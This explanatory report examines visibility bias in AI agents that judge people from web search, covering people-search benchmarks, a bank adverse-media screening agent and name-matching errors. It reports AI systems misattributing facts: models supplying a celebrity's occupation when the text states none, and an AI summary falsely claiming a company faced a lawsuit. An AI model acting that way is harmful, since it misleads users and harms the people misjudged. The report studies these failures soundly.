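# Online visibility bias when AI agents judge credibility from web search

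## How an AI agent judges a person from the web, and where visibility can enter

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works toward a goal in several steps. It can query a search engine, open the results and choose what to look up next. Developers have built such agents to screen bank customers, find job candidates and profile named strangers. A search-based evaluator is an agent that searches the web and then scores, ranks or recommends people, organizations or sources.

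Such an evaluator works from a person's online footprint, meaning everything a web search can find about that person, whoever published it. Footprints vary widely in size, often for reasons that have little to do with merit. A conference speaker leaves a trail of programs, videos and interviews, while a very good ward nurse may leave one staff page with her name on it. The nurse has a thin footprint, one too small to show what she has done. A footprint can be real evidence, so an evaluator that rates visible people higher may be reasoning well. Visibility bias is favoring someone for a larger footprint by more than the footprint is worth as evidence of the quality being judged.

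### Competence, honesty and reputation

The evaluator tries to estimate credibility. Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, define it as believability and divide it into expertise (being "knowledgeable, experienced, and competent") and trustworthiness (being "well-intentioned, truthful, and unbiased"). A person's online footprint rarely gives equally good evidence of both. For example, a long list of publications is decent evidence that someone knows a field but almost no evidence that they pay their debts.

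Tseng and Fogg also stress that credibility is a perception held by whoever does the judging, and the person judged may be better or worse than they are perceived to be. A credibility score can therefore differ from the facts about the person, and a bias is a regular pattern in that difference.

Tseng and Fogg wrote about how people judge computers, but their account of why people believe each other also applies to computers that judge people. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions, such as that friends tell the truth and car salespeople don't. Reputed credibility rests on what third parties have reported, such as a Nobel Prize, the title of professor, or a link from one website to another. Surface credibility comes from appearances, and experienced credibility comes from first-hand dealings. An agent searching the web has had no dealings with the person, so it lacks the experience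 that a client of ten years would mostly rely on to judge an accountant. It relies instead on reputation, which a large online footprint supplies. When the search finds no reputation, the agent falls back on presumption, and it may presume that anyone good would have appeared in the results. That assumption probably causes much of the trouble with thin footprints.

### From a name to a score

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a working evaluator for banks, which must check customers for signs of financial crime. The program takes a name, with a date of birth or an affiliation if the bank has one, queries Google, and extracts the text of the top ten results. A language model then scores each page from 0 to 1 on three things: how certain it is that the page describes a person of that name, how negative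 the description is, and how risky the activity attributed to the person is. The program averages the scores across the pages, and a final call to the model turns the scores and their justifications into a single verdict. An evaluator that looked for merit instead of misconduct would need much the same sequence of writing queries, retrieving ranked pages, matching the name, reading and scoring. A large web footprint can help a person at each of these steps, and also before the first query.

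Visibility can first enter through model memory, which is what a language model learned in training and can use without searching. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) studied OLMo, a model whose training text is open to inspection. The model's estimates of an entity's popularity followed how often the entity's name appeared in that text more closely than they followed its popularity on Wikipedia. Models can also know more about well-known entities. In a test on 600 entities in three tiers of popularity, *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the reference facts it produced, rose from 0.24 in the lowest tier to 0.39 in the highest. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, barely changed (0.76 and 0.79). This advantage for well-known entities is not universal, since Llama 4 Scout recalled less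 than a tenth of the facts in every tier.

A model with patchy memory may fill the gaps by favoring whatever is famous, which is worse than leaving them open. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that, across 22 models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, the models tended to pick a famous wrong answer over a less famous right one. In one case, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was Marie de' Medici. Marguerite scores 1.00 on a popularity scale derived from Wikipedia page views, and Marie scores 0.36. These were quiz questions about people and things, not judgments of character, but an AI agent that evaluates people must also avoid treating fame as a sign of correctness.

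The model's memory then affects the queries it writes. Chen and Koudas (2026) found in *What Drives AI Citations?* that ChatGPT included a brand in its own searches in 67% of cases when the model already linked that brand to the question, and in 11% otherwise. The same could happen with people. A model asked for a good tax lawyer could search for the three names it remembers. When the user supplies the name, the wording of the queries still matters. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles an expert's public material into skills for AI agents, runs eight searches in parallel, covering essays, talks, interviews, podcasts, books, papers and so on. That suits its purpose, but an evaluator that ran the same searches on the ward nurse would find nothing, or only results about somebody else.

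An AI agent can cite a page only if its search returns that page. When Chen and Koudas replayed 651 commercial questions through ChatGPT's API, all 22,315 pages it cited came from its own search results. The system consulted about 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at rank one and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Part of this difference is due to position alone. When given the same eight sources in shuffled order, ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last, though Google's Gemini showed no such effect. If searches for people behave similarly, someone with forty pages has forty chances at a top place, compared with one for someone with a single page.

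Who wrote a page also matters. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) reports that AI search engines strongly favor "earned" media, meaning coverage by third parties, over pages that a brand publishes about itself. This is a sensible guard against self-promotion, but applied to individuals it would put many people at a disadvantage, because anyone can put up a personal website and few can get a newspaper to write about them. However, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines return a more diverse set of websites than traditional ones do. This could give obscure pages a better chance of being found, though a wider range of websites does not necessarily mean a wider range of people.

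The next step is name matching, in which the agent decides whether a page is about the person in question or someone with the same name. Famous people have an advantage here that better search alone will not remove. *Select, Don't Train* (2026) examined cases in which GPT-5.4-mini had to identify which entity a word in a text referred to. In several texts, "England" meant the football team, but the model kept choosing the country even though the team was on the list of candidates. The example isn't about people, but an unknown David Miller with a well-known namesake faces the same risk. If the namesake's pages fill the top ten results, the agent either attributes the namesake's record to him, good or bad, or correctly discards the pages and has nothing left to judge him by.

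Some designers handle ambiguous names more carefully than others. *mimeo* uses one search and one model call to check whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the tool prompts the user to choose, or stops when no user is present. The bank-screening agent rates how likely each page is to describe "a person named" followed by the person's name. Read literally, that wording would give a page about a namesake the top score.

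When an agent reads search results, it has to weigh pages against each other. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting statements about invented entities, attributed to invented sources, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. All the models tended to side with the newspaper with the larger circulation and the social media account with more followers, cues the paper classes as reputed credibility. When a less credible source's claim appeared more than once, the models' preference could flip in its favor. Claims about a person with a large web footprint are often repeated, since event pages and directories copy the same biography from each other. Follower counts do not affect all models the same way, however. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and found that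 some favored sources with more followers and some favored sources with fewer.

Last, the evaluator has to turn what it read into a score and decide how to treat missing information. It can report that the evidence is insufficient, or it can lower the score. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a test of people-search tools, scores missing evidence as zero. Models sometimes penalize missing evidence without being told to. In an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Meta's model Llama rated the website Good Day Temple low because "I couldn't find any information" about the site being reputable. Human raters also rated the site low, so Llama's rating was right, but the same reason would apply equally to any good site it had no information about.

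### When favoring the visible is sound

An agent can learn a great deal from a person's rich web footprint. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from little more than a name and an affiliation and assembles a profile from public pages, with over 90% factual accuracy, in ten minutes and for under three dollars. Such facts can support a judgment of competence. It is harder to decide what to conclude when an agent finds nothing, and the answer depends on how common footprints are among comparable people.

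How much an empty search should lower an agent's estimate of a person's competence depends on how common online footprints are in that person's line of work. As an invented example, suppose that half of 200 consultants are competent, and that 60% of the competent ones and 30% of the incompetent ones have an online footprint. A consultant picked at random has a 50% chance of being competent. A search that finds nothing leaves 40 competent consultants and 70 incompetent ones, so the chance falls to 40 in 110, or 36%, and the agent is right to rate that consultant lower. Now suppose that half of 200 nurses are competent, but only 6% of the competent ones and 3% of the incompetent ones appear online. A search that finds nothing leaves 94 competent nurses and 97 incompetent ones, so the chance falls only to 94 in 191, or 49%.

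| Group (invented figures) | Competent people with a footprint | Incompetent people with a footprint | Chance of competence if the search finds a footprint | Chance of competence if it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Nurses | 6% | 3% | 67% | 49% |

In both groups, competent people are twice as likely as incompetent ones to have a footprint, so finding one raises the chance that a person is competent to 67%. The effect of finding none differs greatly between the groups. If a share *a* of competent people and a share *b* of incompetent people have a footprint, a failed search multiplies the odds of competence by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). That factor is 0.57 for the consultants and 0.97 for the nurses, so a failed search is almost no evidence about a nurse's competence.

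An evaluator that applies the consultants' rates to the nurses gives 36% when the correct figure is 49%, and it makes this error for 94 of every 100 competent nurses. This is visibility bias in the strict sense. It comes from using rates from the wrong population, and can occur without any dislike of obscure people or error in the arithmetic. A model that learned from the web what competent people look like can easily make this mistake, because its examples were mostly people who are on the web.

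An evaluator cannot always tell which group a person belongs to. If it faces consultants and nurses in equal numbers and cannot tell them apart, its best estimate after an empty search is 134 in 301, or 45%. That figure is right on average but too low for nurses. Not knowing the person's group partly excuses this error, but not when the evaluator has the person's job title and ignores it, since the title usually identifies the group.

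Repetition can also make an agent overconfident. One footprint, such as a press release, doubles the odds from even to two to one, or 67%. If the agent finds three copies of the same press release and counts them as independent evidence, it doubles the odds three times, to eight to one, and reports 89% instead of 67%.

People have shown a similar bias when judging scientists. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that eminent scientists get disproportionate credit for their contributions, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that "unto every one that hath shall be given". He also proposed that a finding becomes more visible when a high-ranking scientist introduces it, so credit and visibility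 can reinforce each other.

### Two ways to test for the bias

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton wrote that to show that credit favors the famous, one must compare contributions whose quality is "identical or at least much the same". He considered joint papers and simultaneous discoveries close enough, but researchers who study language models can create cases that match exactly.

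A swap test keeps the content fixed, changes only the name or the prestige cues, and records whether the judgment changes. A prestige cue is a sign of standing, such as a famous name, a venue or a citation count. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) holds the content of papers constant and varies five signals of authority. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tests judgments of people by building artificial candidate profiles and systematically varying their attributes, including ratings and reputation badges, to measure how much weight a model gives to each. This method isolates a cause. An audit of a live system can show that well-known brands appear more often, but as Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) point out in *The Popular Get More Popular*, it cannot separate the effects of the name from those of the content.

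Swap tests have two weaknesses. First, the content may reveal the identity. When Monaco and colleagues replaced every name on their product pages, models could still guess the original brand 38% of the time. Second, a positive result does not necessarily show visibility bias. Monaco and colleagues use the criterion "equal rank at equal content", under which any movement is unfair. Visibility bias as defined above is narrower, since a prestige cue may carry information that the content does not. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were medical and 19% when they were about computer vision, so the models seem to have used the journal's name fairly selectively. A swap test measures how far a cue moves the judgment, but other evidence is needed to establish how far it should have moved.

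A researcher can test for this bias by comparing the evaluator's scores with an independent record of quality and checking whether the errors vary with footprint size. In the invented example, the evaluator gave some nurses a 36% chance of being competent. The record would show that 49% of them were, so the bias would be 13 points. The study that produced the Good Day Temple example compares models' ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news sources. Llama guessed that the *Witney Gazette*'s website was a local news site and rated it medium, while the service rated it high. A pattern of such errors across hundreds of little-known sites would be much stronger evidence of bias than this single case.

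The method depends on a record that does not itself reward visibility. Exam results or patient outcomes might qualify. Awards are a poor choice, for a reason Merton gives in his first paper. The French Academy has only forty seats, so however well it chooses, it must leave out people as able as its members. Merton said these people occupied the "forty-first chair" and listed Descartes, Rousseau and Proust among them. An evaluator that passed them over would have looked accurate when checked against the membership list.

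## A people-search benchmark that scores missing evidence as zero

A people-search tool takes a description, such as "machine learning engineers in Boston who have worked on large language models", and returns a list of names. PeopleSearchBench, published in March 2026, measures how well such tools work. The arithmetic of its scoring rule also shows what can happen to qualified people when there is almost no information about them online.

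The benchmark tests four platforms on 119 queries in several languages. Lessie, Exa and Juicebox offer people search, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can also search the web. For each query, a language model lists the criteria a person must meet, 2.7 on average. A checking program then searches the live web for each person a platform returned, and a model decides whether that person meets each criterion.

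### The rule and what it does to two engineers

The model has three verdicts to choose from. "Met" earns 1 point, "partly met" 0.5 and "not met" 0. It has no way to answer that it could not tell, so a criterion for which the search turns up nothing goes under "not met", just like a criterion that the evidence contradicts. The person's relevance is the average of the scores *s* over the *n* criteria:

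rel(*p*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

A person with a relevance of at least 0.5 counts as qualified.

Suppose two engineers both meet the Boston query's three criteria: the job, the city and experience with language models. The first has a LinkedIn page, a conference talk and some public code that confirm all three, so she scores (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.0. The second appears only on her firm's staff page, which gives her name and job title. She scores (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33, and the benchmark does not count her as qualified. Giving her two zeros is equivalent to being certain that she lives elsewhere and has no experience with language models. Even for the invented consultants in the previous section, an empty search lowered the chance of competence only to 36%.

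Strict scoring is reasonable because platforms do return people who don't fit, with links that prove nothing. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing*, a technical report from the people-search company DINQ, fetched the pages that rival systems cited for their candidates and found 21% to 27% outright unsupported. If a benchmark credited every unverified claim, a platform could raise its score by inventing people whom nobody can check. A score of 0.33 is therefore defensible as a grade for the platform, which supplied a third of the proof, but it is wrong as a grade for the engineer. A developer who tunes a product to do well on the benchmark also has a reason to stop returning people like her.

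A platform's overall score averages three parts: how relevant its top results are, how many qualified people it finds, and how useful the returned profiles are. Profiles score higher on the last part if they include contact details, work history and education. Returning the second engineer therefore lowers a platform's score on all three parts.

### The results, and what the human check can detect

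| Overall score out of 100 | Lessie | Exa | Claude Code | Juicebox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 68.2 | 64.7 | 50.5 | 65.7 |
| Sales prospecting | 60.6 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| Finding experts | 70.4 | 61.2 | 57.0 | 44.2 |
| Finding influencers | 62.3 | 41.6 | 43.2 | 31.1 |
| All queries | 65.2 | 55.0 | 46.0 | 45.8 |

Juicebox does well on recruiting but badly on experts and influencers. It returned results for only 71% of the expert queries, which the benchmark paper attributes to the number of targets without LinkedIn profiles. A tool built around professional profiles also often misses influencers, though they are hardly obscure. How much evidence a tool finds about someone can therefore depend on which sources it searches. Searching more kinds of sources should help some people whom a single database overlooks, but it won't help the engineer with one staff page.

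The ranking of the platforms is stable. Lessie stayed first when the authors changed the weights, the judging model and the threshold for a qualified person (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7). But this stability is little evidence of how the benchmark treats individuals. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 disqualifies the second engineer without changing the order of the top two platforms.

To validate the automatic verdicts, two trained annotators judged 200 person-query pairs without knowing which platform had returned each person. The model's agreement with them on the criteria reached a kappa of 0.84, a strong result on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators had the same web search tools as the program. For the second engineer, they would find the same staff page, see nothing about Boston or language models, and probably reach the same verdicts, so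 the validation would count a shared mistake as agreement. It can show that the model interprets evidence much as people do, but not that the evidence is complete.

Detecting the bias requires information about the engineer that did not come from the web. Sood's *RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project, partly provides this. It grades recruiting systems on 1,594 pairs of a résumé and a job by how far each candidate got in the interviews, and a candidate with no web presence can still interview well. However, professional recruiters had already screened everyone in the data. If they looked candidates up online, the data may leave out the people who were hurt by a thin web presence.

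PeopleSearchBench warns that people with little online presence "may be systematically underevaluated", and calls this a bias toward "publicly visible professionals". It does not estimate the size of the bias, and none of its robustness tests varies how much information about a person is available online.

Lessie ranks first on a benchmark that its own team built. Lessie's *#1 in AI People Search* calls it an "independent benchmark" and a few lines later says "We built" it. The same page says Exa reached 89.7% of Lessie's performance on influencers, but that figure is the share of queries for which Exa returned any results. Exa's score was about two thirds of Lessie's. In Lessie's favor, the team has published the code and queries, and Lessie's lead grows from 10 points to 14 when the part of the score that rewards full profiles is removed. Still, Lessie sells broad web search, and its benchmark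 judges results using only evidence from the web.

The stated test dates are also wrong. The paper places the tests in January 2025, but its judging model is Gemini 3 Flash, which Google unveiled on December 17, 2025, according to eWeek's *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025). January 2026 would also be too early, because the paper names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released on February 17, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*. At least some of the work must have been done in the few weeks before publication. The dates matter to anyone who wants to repeat the tests, since the verdicts depend on what was online at the time.

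### Other tests with people who are easy to find

Like PeopleSearchBench, other benchmarks depend on people being visible online. In Exa's people-search test, the correct answer to a targeted lookup is the person's online profile, so nobody without a profile can be a correct answer. The recruiting tasks in *xbench* (2025), which tests AI agents on professional work, use information that people have disclosed about themselves through reliable media or websites.

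Chen and colleagues had a good reason to test their profiling agent from the previous section on visible people. They wanted to see how much a stranger could find out in a "worst-case" for privacy. For their main experiment, they chose 30 consenting scholars with a large amount of reliable public data, all first authors at a recent computer science conference. With GPT-4.1, the agent collected about 101 facts per scholar. In a second study of 30 volunteers with varied ages and occupations, it collected about 68 per person with the same model, a third fewer.

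Even 68 facts is a lot, and people who volunteer for an audit of their online presence may not be typical. The authors note that scholars, who made up half of their participants, are unusually exposed, and they call the leakage they observed a potential upper bound. The accuracy figure is also of limited use for judging credibility because it covers only the facts that the agent found. An agent that finds three facts about a nurse and gets all three right is 100% accurate, even if none of them concerns her nursing.

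Omissions are just as hard to see in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests an agent that searches research databases and the web to document what medical researchers have achieved. The test covered ten University of Illinois Chicago scholars with career-development awards, whose grants and papers leave official records. Two staff members reviewed 507 findings, and both kept 82% of them, some after edits. This is useful evidence about what the agent proposed. The reviewers added nothing it had missed, but they worked from its list and had no separate record to compare it with.

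The study does include a separate check on recall, which here means the share of scholars' existing profile pages that a search finds. For five of the scholars, a person and the agent searched independently. Together they found 33 profiles, and each found 82% of that pool, or about 27. If 17 more profiles existed that neither had found, the agent's true recall would be 27 in 50, or 54%, but the reported figure would still be 82%. Arvan and colleagues acknowledge that a profile that every search missed is "invisible" to the measure.

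DINQ's benchmark has the same blind spot on a larger scale. He and colleagues compared 21 systems on 691 requests and measured each system's recall against all the relevant people the 21 had found. DINQ's own agent came first, finding 24% of them. Nine in ten of the people it returned appeared in no other system's results. Because the results overlapped so little, all 21 systems probably missed many suitable people.

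### A verdict of "insufficient evidence"

The obvious fix is to let the evaluator answer that it does not know. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, uses the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". It tells the judge to use "refuted" only for claims that the evidence contradicts. The paper warns that without this rule, a naive judge confuses a source that doesn't mention a claim with one that denies it, which inflates the count of false claims. Under these verdicts, the second engineer would have one criterion marked "supported" and two marked "insufficient". Her score would lie between 0.33 and 1.0, and the evaluator should report that range.

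The evaluator shouldn't treat all missing evidence alike. If a state's register of licensed nurses is complete and a name is not on it, that person is almost certainly not licensed there. Absence from general web search results is weaker evidence. After a search, the agent built by Arvan and colleagues marks each part of a scholar's record as found, "confirmed absent", or "searched and empty". It could not query Google Scholar or open LinkedIn, so an empty result sometimes meant only that the agent could not reach the page. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests how language models treat missing support by default, when told the rule explicitly, and when told to fall back on "Unknown".

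Models have been poor at using such a verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in the second competition on *AVeriTeC*, a collection of real-world claims labeled by fact-checkers, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with too little or conflicting evidence. It also cites work in which large models answered even when the material they were given was insufficient.

Worse, a model may admit ignorance about unknown people but not about famous ones. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) put the names of 995 public figures from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages into short texts about ordinary people. One text says only that the person has joined a community choir and practices every evening. The models had to label the person's occupation, age and country from the text alone, and could answer "cannot determine", the only correct answer for a text like this. GPT-5.6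 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation 17 percentage points more often than it gave the same label to an invented name in an identical text. When a text stated facts that contradicted the celebrity's life, none of the three models tested fell back on memory. The problem appeared only when evidence was missing, which is the case an "insufficient evidence" verdict is meant to handle.

Instructions that promised a bonus for specific answers raised the rate of these errors by 12.4 points, so a developer who penalizes "don't know" is likely to get more of them. A one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous removed the errors, and so did hiding the name. A searching agent needs the name to search, but its developer could hide it before the scoring step, though a long profile might still reveal who the person is.

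Even if the model applies the verdict evenly, the person reading the results can undo the benefit. A recruiter who receives 20 verified candidates and 10 marked "insufficient evidence", and has time for eight interviews, will probably take all eight from the 20. For the other ten, the outcome is the same as a score of zero. DINQ's agent can return a verdict of "unverifiable", and He and colleagues argue that withholding judgment on such candidates is correct behavior. But the agent also expresses doubt through a lower confidence number, and anyone who sorts by that number will push thinly documented people to the bottom. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites some evidence of a related problem in news reading, from a study of AI fact checks of headlines in which an "unsure" answer was not neutral in its effect on readers.

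So the verdict helps only if it leads to a further step, such as asking the candidate for documents or setting aside a few interviews for people the search could not assess. Some candidates may not reply. At the Chicago program, only 11.9% of scholars answered requests for information about their work, though a job applicant has a much stronger reason to respond.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

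No published experiment appears to have kept a person's abilities fixed, varied only how much a web search could find about them, and compared the scores. The closest is another part of Wang and Song's study, which used applicant profiles that listed only hobbies. Putting a famous name on the profile raised the leadership rating by 0.22 points out of ten with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.28 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These effects are small, and they come from the models' memory because the models did not search. The names belonged to some of the best-known people in the world, mostly actors, athletes and musicians, who are far more famous than an engineer with forty web pages.

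The tools for the missing experiment exist. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) builds an artificial internet for testing AI agents and sets each website's publishing rate independently of its credibility, so counting articles doesn't help an agent find the truth. A researcher could do the same with people by inventing 200 engineers, making half of them skilled, and giving each one either forty pages or two at random. A careful evaluator might well rate a skilled engineer with two pages below a skilled engineer with forty, because it has less evidence. For the same reason, it should rate an unskilled engineer with two pages above an unskilled one with forty. Its average estimate of the chance that an engineer is skilled should therefore be 50% in both the two-page and forty-page groups. If the average were lower for the two-page group, the gap would be visibility bias, because the number of pages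 in this artificial world is unrelated to skill.

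## Screening bank customers for bad news

Before a bank opens an account, it has to check whether the customer might be involved in money laundering, fraud or corruption. Part of that check is adverse media screening, a search of public sources for reports that link the customer to crime. A high score in this screening counts against the customer, so an online footprint can hurt as well as help, and having none can be an advantage.

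International standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, require banks to find out who their customers are and what they want their accounts for. Official lists of sanctioned people cover only part of the risk, because a newspaper may report on a bribery scheme years before any authority acts. According to Chernakov and colleagues, the European Union's fourth anti-money-laundering directive introduced screening of public media, specifically "reports in reputable newspapers", and the fifth requires automation. They take this history from a blog post by Ripjar, a company that sells screening software. A new EU regulation will replace much of these directives and apply directly in every member state.

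Simple screening tools search for keywords, which produces many false alarms. A language model helps innocent customers because it can tell "arrested for fraud" from "arrested development of the project", an example given by Chernakov and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg. The large commercial databases do not disclose how they score people, but the agent these researchers built has open code, which makes it much easier to see how such a verdict is reached.

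### How the Luxembourg agent reaches a verdict

The program uses the top ten Google results for the customer's name. It can filter out sites that its developers consider irrelevant, such as social media profiles and generic directories. Those sites rarely report crimes, but many people appear nowhere else online.

Next, the program cuts each page's text into chunks of up to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Neighboring chunks overlap by a tenth so that a sentence at the boundary is not lost. The program converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can find the chunks closest to a given question.

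A language model then answers the three questions about identity, negativity and risk for each page, giving a score and a written justification for each answer. For negativity and risk, it must rely only on what the page explicitly states.

The program averages the scores for each of the three questions across the pages. In a final call, the model receives all the scores and justifications and rates, again from 0 to 1, how risky it would be for the bank to take the customer on. The program uses this rating as the final score instead of calculating one from the three averages. Chernakov and colleagues have not calibrated the scores as probabilities, so a score of 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of crime.

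Averaging risk scores over pages favors people with many pages. Suppose an executive has one page about a bribery investigation, which the model rates 0.9 for risk, and nine harmless pages rated 0. Her mean risk is 0.09. A shopkeeper whose only page reports the same investigation gets 0.9. The final call to the model includes the scores for individual pages, so it can correct for this, but only if the bad page is among the top ten results. A few more interviews and conference biographies might push it to rank eleven. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent misses any report that ranks too low, and that search engine optimization affects what it finds.

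### The scores, and who was missing from the test

Chernakov and colleagues tested the agent on four groups of people with three language models. The mean final scores were as follows.

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean" names | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Holders of prominent public office, past or present | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
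| People under US sanctions | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

The groups rank in the order a bank would want, with a wide gap between the first and the last. But the "clean" names belong to computer scientists who publish heavily at major conferences. They were chosen, reasonably, because prolific academics are unlikely to be financial criminals, but they are also unusually easy to find online. A search for one of them probably returns ten pages of papers, talks and university profiles, all harmless and nearly all about the right person. Their low scores therefore don't show how an innocent person with one page of results, or none, would score.

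The sanctioned group is also easier to identify than it seems, because a search for a sanctioned person's name may well return the sanctions notice itself, which the agent then only has to read. Banks already check sanctions lists, so screening the news is most useful for finding wrongdoers who are not yet on one, and the test had no such group.

The closest is the watchlist group, whom financial regulators have already warned about, fined or banned, and they average only about 0.17. Many of the violations may be minor, and the paper describes the gradation as appropriate. The average may also be low because little about these people reached the top ten results. The means alone don't show whether the offenses were mild or the agent never saw the serious ones.

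### When the bad news is missing, or is about someone else

A bank learns very little about a customer's honesty from an empty search. Suppose that 10 of a bank's 1,000 customers launder money and that the press has written about one of them. The agent catches that one. Among the other 999 customers, 9 launder money, so a clean result lowers the chance of wrongdoing only from 1% to 0.9%. A low score for such a customer is still reasonable, but almost entirely because most customers are honest. Missing evidence counts in a person's favor here, unlike in the people-search benchmark, where it counted against them. The agent also reads only English, so it would miss a fraudster whose trial was covered only in Romanian.

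Prominent people have the opposite problem. The officeholders in the test scored two to five times as high as the computer scientists. Some of the difference may reflect real risk, since public office brings opportunities for corruption. But journalists also watch officeholders far more closely than computer scientists, and one of the agent's three questions is how negative the description is. The agent gives old stories the same weight as new ones, so an allegation that came to nothing fifteen years ago can still raise the score. To separate risk from scrutiny, a researcher would need to test officeholders whose conduct is known from a source other than the press.

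Name matching also puts obscure people at risk. Suppose David Miller, the unknown man with a well-known namesake, is a plumber who wants a business account. His bank's search returns these ten pages (the scores are invented).

| Who the page describes | Pages | Is this a person named David Miller? | How negative? | How risky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fund manager convicted of fraud | 7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
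| A novelist | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| The plumber | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean over the ten pages | | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Every page describes a person named David Miller, so the first question rules none of them out. A better question would include the customer's date of birth and trade. Even if the model then gave the plumber's page a 1 for identity and the other nine a 0, the means for negativity and risk would stay at 0.65 and 0.63, because the program averages each question separately. The plumber's account would then depend on whether the model, in its final call, identifies the bad pages as being about a different man.

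One repair is to weight each page's risk score *c* by its identity score *a*:

risk = (*a*₁*c*₁ + *a*₂*c*₂ + … + *a*₁₀*c*₁₀) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₁₀)

If the model assigns no chance that the nine other pages are about the plumber, his risk falls to 0. If it assigns each page a 5% chance, his risk is 0.315/1.45, or 0.22. That is still too high, because the formula counts seven reports of one trial as seven separate chances. All seven are about the same man, so a 5% chance that he is the plumber should contribute about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. The same formula would give a score of 0.005 to a David Miller with nine harmless pages of his own and one about the fund manager, because nine pages dilute the risk more than the plumber's single page does.

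Chernakov and colleagues say that the agent may confuse people who share a name, and they intend it to support human reviewers, not replace them. A bank can catch this error more easily than most evaluators because it holds the customer's identity documents, which it can compare with the age or town that news reports often give. But the test did not include innocent people with a notorious namesake, so it does not show how often the agent would mistake one for the other.

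### Blamed for what someone else did

A credit bureau found thousands of such people without using AI. In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check and told him that he was on a "terrorist list", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some* (2021). The list was the US Treasury's register of people with whom American companies may not do business, which the Luxembourg test also used for its sanctioned group. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only names. The law professor Eric Goldman explains in his blog post *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision* that if a Joe Smith was on the list, TransUnion flagged every Joe Smith. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, Ramirez and his wife still bought a car that day, but in her name only.

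He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of false alert, and a jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned that award 5–4 and sent the case back (SCOTUSblog, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*). It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses had suffered concrete harm and could sue for damages. *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* (Bloomberg Law, 2021) summarizes Justice Kavanaugh's reasoning that, for the rest, the risk to their reputations never materialized. When a bank runs an agent as a customer applies, a false alert goes straight to the person deciding on the application.

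In November 2021, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), that matching on names alone is not a reasonable procedure for a credit bureau. The opinion did not change the underlying law, which requires "maximum possible accuracy", and the CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025.

A language model can link bad news to a company even when the names don't match. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. One of them described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, and listed four sources. In the complaint served with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the company says that no such lawsuit existed and that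 none of the four sources reported one. Two of the sources, a press release and a news story about the attorney general's real case against other solar companies, never mentioned Wolf River. Most likely, the system retrieved pages about the company's industry and attributed their contents to the company.

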